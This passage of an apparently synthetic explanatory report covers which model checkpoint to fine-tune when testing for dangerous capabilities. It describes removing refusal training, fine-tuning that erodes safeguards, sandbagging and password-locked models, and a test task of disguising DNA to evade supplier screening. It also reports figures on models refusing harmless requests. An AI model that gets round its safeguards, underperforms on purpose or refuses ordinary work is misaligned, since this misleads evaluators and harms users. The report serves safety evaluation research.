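# Which version of an AI model to fine-tune when testing for dangerous capabilities: base, helpful-only or safety-trained

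## What are the three versions of a model, and why does the choice between them matter?

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Before releasing a model, some developers test whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack, for instance with a biological weapon or against computer networks. They can make the test more demanding by first training the model further on the dangerous subject. Further training is called fine-tuning, and when it aims to raise ability in one subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, it is called domain fine-tuning.

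A developer can start fine-tuning from any of three main checkpoints. The base checkpoint is the model after it has learned to predict text but before it learns to act as an assistant. The safety-trained checkpoint is a finished assistant that refuses harmful requests, and it is usually the version released to the public. The helpful-only checkpoint is a finished assistant meant to comply with every request, including harmful ones. The choice matters because the same domain fine-tuning can produce different test scores depending on the starting checkpoint, and a decision to release the model may depend on the score.

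### From raw text to an assistant

Most companies keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training a family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). An outsider can therefore follow one of these models from start to finish.

The first stage is pre-training. The model trains on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of crawled text and scientific papers, and each step slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Two shorter stages follow, first midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then training on long documents. The result is Olmo 3 Base. A base checkpoint continues text. Given a question, it may answer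 or may continue with more questions, because web pages do both. Base models and assistants have become less distinct, though. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked "thinking traces" in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so even their base checkpoint has been trained on some assistant-like text.

Everything after this is post-training. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, gives the standard definition: developers collect pairs of prompts and responses and train the model to predict the response token by token, much as in pre-training, so that it learns to imitate the examples. The next stage is preference training, which uses two responses to the same prompt and shifts the model's probability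 towards the better one.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of response that earn high rewards more likely. The scorer can be a second model trained on people's preferences or, where a program can check the answer, a fixed rule. What the model learns from either method depends on the examples and the rewards, so the same method can teach a model to decline a request for weapons advice or to stop declining. Neither method requires a particular starting point. For example, Ettinger and colleagues trained one variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from the base checkpoint.

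Post-training takes much less time than the training before it. On a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days to reach its base checkpoint and about 9 more to become an assistant. Someone who obtains finished weights therefore does not have to pay for the most expensive part of training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, so that person gets most of what the model knows as well.

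### Where the refusals come in

Many developers mix safety training with other post-training instead of leaving it for a separate last stage, so they can't get a helpful-only checkpoint simply by saving a copy of the model before safety training begins. The data table in *OLMo-Detect* shows that the post-training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has a subset labelled "Safety and Non-Compliance" alongside one for following precise instructions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise describes a standard instruction-tuning recipe as one that includes some safety training and examples of refusal.

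Safety training mixes refusals with helpful answers because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. The model has to learn which requests to refuse while it learns to help with the rest. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) report that developers get better results by fine-tuning on both harmless responses to harmful prompts and helpful responses to ordinary ones than by just instructing the model to refuse. Some of the refusal data consists of demonstrations for the model to imitate, and the rest consists of comparisons in which the harmless response is labeled as preferable to the harmful one.

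A "version from before safety training" may therefore not exist, except as the base checkpoint, which is not yet a competent assistant. A developer that wants a helpful-only checkpoint has to make one. It can run post-training again, or run a parallel branch of it, without the refusal data. Or it can take the safety-trained checkpoint and train the refusals away by rewarding the model for complying, which is called anti-refusal training. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version that exists alongside others during training, but its account of the training process doesn't explain how the company produces that version. A checkpoint meant to be helpful-only may still refuse occasionally, and these refusals are called residual refusals.

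Even the base checkpoint can carry a safeguard. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pre-training data, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. To the extent that the filter works, that knowledge is missing from the base checkpoint and every checkpoint trained from it, so this safeguard, unlike a refusal, can't be avoided by going back to an earlier checkpoint.

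### Why developers fine-tune their own models

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it refused, or because the tester gave it a poor prompt or no tools. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the last two explanations and draw out the model's full capability, whether by prompting, tools, more computation per answer or fine-tuning. For Shah and colleagues, the score that counts is the one a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of elicitation.

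Elicitation matters most when a developer wants to claim that its model cannot do something. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that the risk is acceptable because the system is too weak to do serious harm, even when it tries. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, works out how users or the system itself could cause unacceptable outcomes if nobody had restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. The developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks, and the model still fails. The conclusion also assumes, among other things, that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability in question and that the model will stay incapable as people modify it after release.

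Evaluators fine-tune a model before testing it because a plain test of the released version cannot distinguish refusal from inability. The model fails either way, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI gives this as a reason for caution with open-weight models, since after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Its companion study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), says a key flaw of earlier tests was that they examined only the released version. Models with private weights are also at risk, because thieves might take the weights and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have already shown that tampering is possible through such services.

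Fine-tuning also offers some protection against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning as evidence that a developer has tried hard enough to bring out a model's capabilities, but with two reservations. The worked solutions in the training data may be poor ones for that model to learn from, or the training may not carry over to tasks the model has not seen.

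### The score and the gain

A developer who fine-tunes and tests a model can report two different numbers. Write *s* for the test score of the starting checkpoint and *f* for the score after domain fine-tuning. The fine-tuned score is *f*. The gain is

*g = f − s*.

The gain from fine-tuning and the final score can rank two checkpoints differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety-trained checkpoint refuses most of the questions and scores 15 out of 100, then reaches 60 after fine-tuning. A helpful-only checkpoint of the same model starts at 58 and reaches 66. Anyone comparing the gains, 45 points and 8, would find the safety-trained checkpoint more alarming, though much of its gain may come only from the model no longer refusing. If the developer had set its danger threshold at a score of 65, only the helpful-only checkpoint would have crossed it.

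Inability arguments rest on an upper-bound claim, namely that no realistic downstream user will raise the model above the score the developer reached. If *a(u)* is the best score that user *u* could achieve, the claim is that

*f ≥ a(u)* for every realistic user *u*.

The starting score *s* does not appear in it. An attacker cares about what the model can do now, not how far it has improved. The gain is useful for judging, for example, whether a particular set of training data was worth collecting, but it cannot support a claim about the ceiling.

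Researchers disagree about whether anything can support such a claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out everything, and a little more fine-tuning or better tools might turn failure into success. This objection is sound against a claim about the model's full potential. It is weaker against the narrower claim above, and the same paper concedes that for misuse by people, evaluators need only consider what people can elicit. Someone still has to decide how much effort a realistic user would make. Shah and colleagues consider the cautious rule of putting in more effort than any attacker would, judge it probably too conservative, and leave the right amount as an open question. The choice of starting checkpoint is part of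 that question, because a bad start can waste a great deal of effort.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

System-level safeguards are protections outside the model's weights, unlike refusals, which are trained into them. For example, a company that serves a model over the internet can filter what users send and what the model returns, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and restrict access to people it has vetted.

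Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users of Mythos get more permissive ones. Mythos is still a safety-trained model, not the helpful-only version, because removing filters doesn't undo safety training. Anthropic does write at one point that Mythos "has no safeguards", but it reports in the same document that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and it treats the helpful-only variant as separate.

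Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its filters. If the developer tests a fine-tuned checkpoint without the filters, the score therefore measures what someone who has the weights could do. It doesn't measure how well the filters would stop an ordinary customer. Filters hardly matter for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues say that external safety tools are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can also undo the safeguards inside any model.

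### Two ways to start from the wrong place

The choice of starting checkpoint can make a test underestimate what attackers could do. If a safety-trained checkpoint still refuses some requests after domain fine-tuning, the test counts those refusals as failures, even though an attacker could remove them first. A base checkpoint can also lead to an underestimate, because it lacks skills learned in post-training. The gpt-oss models, for example, learned to reason step by step and use tools during post-training, so a developer who started from their base checkpoint would have to teach those skills again or do without them. An attacker who downloads the released weights gets a model that already has those skills.

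The opposite mistake is to overestimate what attackers could do. A developer can build a helpful-only checkpoint with private data and its best training methods, and the result may be more capable than anything outsiders could make by removing the safety training from the released model. The developer may also start from a base checkpoint that it will never publish. The score is then too high, and the developer may withhold or restrict a useful model because of a threat that nobody can pose.

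A score that is too high can still support an inability claim if it falls below the danger threshold, because attackers with a worse starting point should do no better. If it is above the threshold, the developer can't tell whether real attackers would reach the threshold too. A score that is too low is a real warning if it is above the threshold, but if it is below, the developer has no grounds for saying that the model is safe to release.

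## How much can refusals lower a measured capability score?

Refusals can eliminate nearly all of a model's score on a test of explicit questions about weapons, but may lower it by only a point or two on a multiple-choice test of milder questions about the same sciences. The loss depends on how often the model refuses and whether it could have correctly answered the questions it refused.

### How a refusal becomes a wrong answer

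An automatic grader compares a response with the correct answer or checks whether the model finished a task. A refusal contains no answer, so the grader gives it zero. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on long tasks, scores refusals this way by default, even in two risk categories where refusing is the safe response. Its release includes a second set of scores that gives credit for those refusals.

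Suppose a test has *N* items, and the model attempts *n* of them and gets *k* right. The compliance rate is *n/N* and the accuracy on attempted items is *k/n*. Multiplying them gives the score, *k/N*:

*score = compliance rate × accuracy on attempted items*.

In an invented example, a safety-trained model attempts 40% of the items and gets 60% of those right, so it scores 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%. A helpful-only version of the same model attempts 98% at the same accuracy and scores 0.98 × 0.60 = 59%. Refusals account for the whole 35-point difference. If both versions got only 20% of attempted items right, the same refusals would lower the score by about 12 points, so a given refusal rate lowers the score more when the model is more capable.

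The formula is exact for the score a model actually received. It becomes an assumption when someone uses it to predict what the model would have scored without refusing, because nobody has seen the answers to the refused items. Write *c* for the compliance rate, *a* for the accuracy on attempted items and *b* for the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. Then

*score without refusals = c × a + (1 − c) × b*.

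The test measures *c* and *a* but not *b*. In the invented example, the safety-trained model's score without refusals is 24% plus 60% of *b*, so it could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. If the refused items are as easy as the others, the score is 60%. If the model would get only 30% of the refused items right, the score is 42%. A developer with a danger threshold of 50% would place the model above the threshold under the first assumption and below it under the second.

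### The same test scored two ways

Published results from *ABC-Bench* show how much the treatment of refusals can affect a score. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three biology tasks to carry out with software tools. They left refused attempts out of the averages but reported refusal rates separately, so readers can recalculate the scores with refusals counted as failures. The table does this for one task, designing short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence. Such design work is routine in laboratories but also has malicious uses.

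| Model | Refusal rate | Score on attempts | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did the task perfectly whenever it didn't refuse. If refusals count as zero, its score falls well below that of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and is not far above the human experts' average of 0.33. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because it assumes that the refused attempts would have gone as well as the others.

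In a second task, the model must disguise DNA sequences so that suppliers' safety checks miss them. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, even though the prompt concealed the task's purpose. The formula gives them a score of zero, and their accuracy on attempted items is undefined because they attempted none. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never refused, scored 0.78. The other three might have done better or worse than that, and we can't find out by rescoring their results.

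Liu and colleagues tested only released models, and they counted a refusal error from a company's servers as a refusal. Their refusal rates can therefore include refusals caused by system-level filters as well as those trained into the weights. A developer who tests its own safety-trained checkpoint without filters may see fewer refusals.

### Are the refused items harder?

There is some reason to expect the questions a model refuses to be harder for it than the ones it answers. A request explicit enough to draw a refusal may also require more specialised knowledge, and the developer may have filtered that knowledge out of the training data, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

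Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the answer options and put each question to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, eight or ten times to see how often each model refused. Then they gave the models the same questions with the options. The models got the often-refused questions right about as often as the ones they never refused, and the correlation between refusals and correct answers was not statistically significant. That supports setting *b* equal to *a*, at least for factual knowledge. However, picking one of four options is easier than writing an answer without them, and two small models are weak evidence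 about much larger ones.

Removing refusals did not consistently raise scores on open-ended questions. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) trained the refusals out of five Llama-3 models and compared each with its original on 39 explicit chemistry questions. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 80% of them to refusing 8%, but its score fell from 18% to 15%. The score should have risen several times over if the refused questions had been as easy as the rest. Llama-3.1-70B also refused far less, but its score stayed at 15%. Only Llama-3.3-70B improved, from 15% to 23%.

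The results suggest that the models mostly did not know the answers they had been refusing to give, but the measurement is doubtful. Llama-3.2-3B refused 84% of the questions and still scored 18%, more than the 16% it attempted. Bowen and colleagues point to errors by their automatic grader and put more trust in the multiple-choice scores, which barely changed. The test also had only 39 questions, so each answer changes the score by more than 2.5 percentage points.

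So *b* remains uncertain for open-ended work, where it matters most. Testing a helpful-only checkpoint largely removes the need to guess *b*, because the model attempts the items and the developer can grade its answers.

### Vague answers that count as attempts

A model can also hold back without refusing. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and sorted the responses into five classes instead of two. The models refused outright or deflected in 30.2% of cases. In another 15.8% they complied only partially, addressing the task with caveats and leaving out substantive parts. At the highest risk level, nine of the 18 frontier models showed this pattern.

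A simple count of refusals treats a partial answer as an attempt, so if the grader marks it wrong, it lowers measured accuracy rather than compliance. To continue the invented example, suppose the safety-trained model attempts 40 of 100 items and gets 24 right, but 8 of its 16 wrong answers are deliberately vague. Its measured accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy on the 32 questions it answered in earnest is 75%. A helpful-only version that attempts 98 items at 75% accuracy would score about 74%. Multiplying the measured 60% by the higher compliance rate would predict only 59%, which is 15 points too low. *RefusalBench* classifies responses by how fully the model engaged with the request, not by whether the answer was right, so its classes cannot show how large this error is in practice.

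### Why some tests draw few refusals

Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP results for four models. gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three refused none. This is partly because the questions are milder than real requests for help with a weapon. The multiple-choice format also reduces refusals, since the two models in the study by Epifantsev and colleagues refused many of the same questions when the answer options were removed.

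To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues estimated which next word the models favoured at each of the successive layers that process text. On open-ended questions that Llama-3.1-8B tended to refuse, the probability of a word that opens a refusal rose gradually from about the eleventh layer. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero throughout. When the researchers disabled ten of the components that contribute most to choosing a letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although the effect is small and was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

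This means that a safety-trained checkpoint and a helpful-only one should score about the same on WMDP. But Liu and colleagues point out that question-and-answer tests show what a model knows, not whether it can carry out multi-step research with tools. The tests that measure this research ability are also the ones on which their models refused so often.

The subject matter of a prompt affects the refusal rate even when the task stays the same. The prompts in *RefusalBench* come in sets of three that describe the same task and change only the protein, which ranges from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. Across all models, the refusal rate rose from 20.0% on the harmless version to 33.6% on the intermediate one and 41.8% on the most hazardous. The size of the increase varied widely between models. Grok 4.20's refusal rate rose from 3.0% to 81.7%, while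 Mistral Large 3's stayed below 1% at every level.

Models can also refuse many harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. If a test used such prompts and scored refusals as zero, the older model could score at most 67% and the newer one 23%, regardless of ability. A reader could easily mistake the drop for a loss of ability. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates to the whole service that customers use, including its filters, and not to the weights alone. Refusal rates also differ widely between companies in chemistry, where *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including benign questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

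A compliance rate therefore applies only to the model and the set of questions it was measured on. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of safety tests on 81 models, found no single trait behind the models' scores for refusing harmful requests. This finding rests mainly on one of the four relevant datasets, because scores on the other three were too close to the maximum to be informative. It is still a reason not to use compliance measured on one test to correct the score on another.

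### Llama-3 models with and without their safeguards

The most direct estimate of how much capability refusals hide comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They compared released models with copies whose refusals they had removed, and defined the "safety gap" as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two. A model's effective dangerous capabilities are its ability to give accurate, usable help in response to harmful requests.

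No public test measures that ability directly, and publishing one could be dangerous, so the researchers multiplied two separate measurements. The first was accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. They counted the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. The second was the compliance rate on 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, written by one language model and screened by another to keep only the unsafe ones. The formula is the same as before, but accuracy and compliance now come from different questions.

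The main comparison covered five Llama-3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The researchers removed the refusals in two ways, by further training and by editing the weights directly, but they managed only the training for the largest model.

- Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it.
- Compliance was typically below 5% in the original models and reached as much as 95% in the altered ones.
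- The product stayed below 0.05 for most of the originals, whatever their size. Llama-3.3-70B was the exception because it complied more often to begin with. In the altered models the product grew with size.

The formula explains most of this trend. If removing the refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap is 0.90 times the accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The gap can widen even if the larger models' refusals are no easier to remove, because those models are more accurate. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen scores stay near zero while the underlying capability grew. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5, a second family of models.

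The product again assumes that the model answers explicit questions as well as mild ones, because accuracy is measured on mild questions and compliance on explicit ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it overestimates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions, and the chemistry results from Bowen and colleagues do not rule this out. Multiple-choice accuracy can also fail to show damage. The copies altered by further training usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though their WMDP accuracy had not fallen. Meta released these Llama models in 2024, so the absolute figures are out of date. The reason for the widening gap does not depend on the generation of model, but developers would need to measure the size of the gap again for current models.

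### Reporting capability and refusal separately

A single score can't show whether a model was unable to do a task or refused to do it. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to report a capability result from a version that does not refuse and a refusal result from the version they release. Few companies published both at the time. Each of the four possible combinations of these results has a different consequence for release.

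| Capability without safeguards | Refusals in the released version | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Strong | Probably safe to offer as a service and to publish the weights |
| Not dangerous | Weak | May be safe to release, but later and more capable models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Strong | May be safe as a restricted service; the developer should keep the weights secure and offer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards |
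| Dangerous | Weak | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

Even the most favourable combination is provisional, because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from the chemistry part of WMDP, because models almost never refuse its multiple-choice questions. They used the 39 explicit chemistry questions to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the explicit requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

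A model's classification depends on the limits chosen for accuracy and compliance. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, uses 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance and calls these limits arbitrary. With them, GPT-4o has dangerous capability and weak refusals, o1 has dangerous capability and strong refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even if their weights were published. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, none of the four would count as dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would be a problem mainly for its successors.

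One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, so if the model cannot do serious harm even without safeguards, its refusal rate makes no difference to the decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards will be good enough for later models. That helps with planning but does not answer the objection for the current release. A strong refusal result, however, cannot replace a capability result when outsiders might get the weights.

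In the case studies, multiplying accuracy by compliance gives about 7–11% for o1 and 6–8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two released models would look almost equally harmless on explicit questions. But o1 had considerably more knowledge of the chemistry, so if someone stole both sets of weights and removed the refusals, o1 would be the more capable model.

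## Does domain fine-tuning undo refusal training by itself?

Domain fine-tuning sometimes undoes refusal training by itself. It removes most refusals when the training data contains answers to the kind of request the model refuses. When the data is harmless material about a subject, refusals usually weaken but many survive, so a safety-trained checkpoint can end up scoring lower than a helpful-only one.

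### Why the two starting points might converge

The argument that safety-trained and helpful-only checkpoints converge after domain fine-tuning assumes that refusal training changes how a model responds without removing what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay intact. Domain fine-tuning trains the model to answer questions about the dangerous subject, and each answer is also an example of not refusing. After enough of these examples, the safety-trained checkpoint should comply as often as the helpful-only one and know as much, so the two should score the same.

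The formula from the previous section shows what this requires. After domain fine-tuning, let *c*<sub>S</sub> and *a*<sub>S</sub> be the compliance rate and the accuracy on attempted items of the model that started safety-trained, and let *c*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub> be the same for the one that started helpful-only. The difference between their fine-tuned scores is

*f*<sub>H</sub> − *f*<sub>S</sub> = *c*<sub>H</sub>*a*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>S</sub>*a*<sub>S</sub>.

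The scores are certain to converge only if the compliance rates and the accuracies both converge. If the accuracies match but the model that started safety-trained still refuses more often, that model will score lower.

If the final scores do converge, a developer could fine-tune either version, because the choice affects only the gain from fine-tuning, and an argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability doesn't rely on that gain. Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, so whether the scores converge matters most for open-ended questions and tasks with tools.

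### Harmful and harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that received a 5.

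Training on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama 2. Training on only ten examples raised it to 88.8% and 50.0%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had generalised from a few requests to many kinds of harmful request.

Qi and colleagues then used ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful intent. One pass through a dataset called Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. With another, Dolly, the rates reached 23.9% and 12.1%. Harmless training clearly weakened the safeguards, but at least two-thirds of the instructions still did not get a fully harmful answer. (Some of those responses may have been vague or only partly harmful, so the remainder is not a refusal rate.)

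Fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. An average refusal rate across many kinds of harm may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model still refuses in the one subject a developer wants to test.

### Recovering capabilities that researchers had hidden

A model that stops refusing may still not show everything it can do. Measuring how much ability fine-tuning restores requires knowing the model's full ability in advance, which nobody does for an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities on purpose. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They used a model's score with the password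 as the measure of its full ability, then fine-tuned it without the password and measured how much of that score it recovered.

Training on a single good worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one category of problem usually recovered performance on the others too. When the solutions came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but stayed below its own full ability, however many solutions it was trained on.

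The researchers also tried reinforcement learning in place of worked solutions. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that could solve almost none of the problems. The locked model then produced too few correct answers for training to reinforce.

Password-locking resembles refusal training in that both teach a model to withhold something it can do. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out several ways in which their models may be easier to unlock than real ones:

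- A locked model has practised giving strong answers, whereas a safety-trained model may never have practised the dangerous task.
- The lock can be a simple rule about a password, while whatever hides a real capability may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
- A locked model still attempts the task, so some of its answers may be right. A real model may produce nothing worth rewarding, and this is certainly true of one that always refuses.

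The training data also differs. The researchers unlocked their models by training them on the same kinds of problem they had locked, but a domain dataset may contain none of the requests that a safety-trained model refuses.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether their locks were easy to undo only because they had added them late. They trained very small models on a toy task with the lock present from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the total was still small. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can fully recover a hidden ability when the examples are good and match the hidden task, but they provide little evidence about the effect of domain data that doesn't cover the refused requests.

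### Specialised models that still refuse

Public models fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance show how much refusal behavior remains after ordinary domain fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, all derived from safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Each model received 100 general harmful requests and a separate set of harmful requests from its field.

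| Model and field | Complied with general harmful requests | Complied with harmful requests in its field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 29% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 72% |

Four of the five fine-tuned models still refused almost every general request. All five complied more often in their own field, as one would expect if fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly near the subject of the training data. The table cannot confirm that explanation because Chhabra and colleagues, who were testing a method of repairing refusals, compared the fine-tuned models with repaired copies and not with the originals. The originals may also have complied more often with the field-specific requests.

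If the models refused capability-test questions as often as they refused these field-specific requests, the Llama 2 finance model could score at most about 8% and the Gemma 2 finance model at most 72%.

Chhabra and colleagues also studied the internal activity of the medical version of Llama 2. Earlier research had found a pattern of activity that pushes a model towards refusing. After medical fine-tuning, this pattern still appeared on harmful requests, but at roughly three-quarters of its original strength in the layer they examined.

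How a developer adds refusals may also affect how well they last. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals, made it safe again with a small additional update, and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. One such model went from 0.09 to 0.83 on a measure where lower is safer, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its conventional safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The paper suggests that further training overrides a small update, but it does not test this explanation.

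### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

To test convergence directly, researchers would fine-tune safety-trained and helpful-only versions of the same model on the same dangerous subject and compare the scores. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published such a comparison. Bowen and colleagues had matched pairs of Llama-3 models but did not fine-tune them on chemistry.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, came closest. From each of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base checkpoints, they trained one assistant only on ordinary conversations, which makes it a simple kind of helpful-only checkpoint. They trained another on about 7,700 safe responses to harmful prompts as well. They then gave both assistants the same further training and measured how often their responses to harmful prompts were unsafe.

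| Further training | 7B, no safety data | 7B, safety data | 13B, no safety data | 13B, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 3% | 71% | 9% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 55% | 32% | 50% | 38% |
| SAMSum (summarising chats) | 56% | 30% | 85% | 53% |
| 100 harmless examples chosen to weaken safeguards | 79% | 70% | 77% | 68% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75% | 64% | 82% | 73% |

The two versions were about 60 percentage points apart before further training. They were still 12 to 32 points apart after training on the ordinary datasets, but only 9 to 11 points apart after training on the two sets of 100 examples. The gap shrank in every case, but it nearly closed only when the data was harmful or the researchers had selected it for its effect on safeguards.

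In this experiment, safety training also did not make the models worse at learning a new task. On a measure of how closely summaries matched the reference ones after training on SAMSum, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51% with safety data and 40% without. The larger model scored 52% and 51%. On Alpaca, the versions with safety data also scored slightly higher. If the same held in biology or cybersecurity, remaining refusals would be the main reason for a difference in fine-tuned scores. But summarising a chat is very different from planning an experiment, and neither SAMSum nor Alpaca gives the model anything to refuse.

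### How reliable are the measurements?

Two studies from the National Research Council Canada give reasons to treat all these percentages with caution. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

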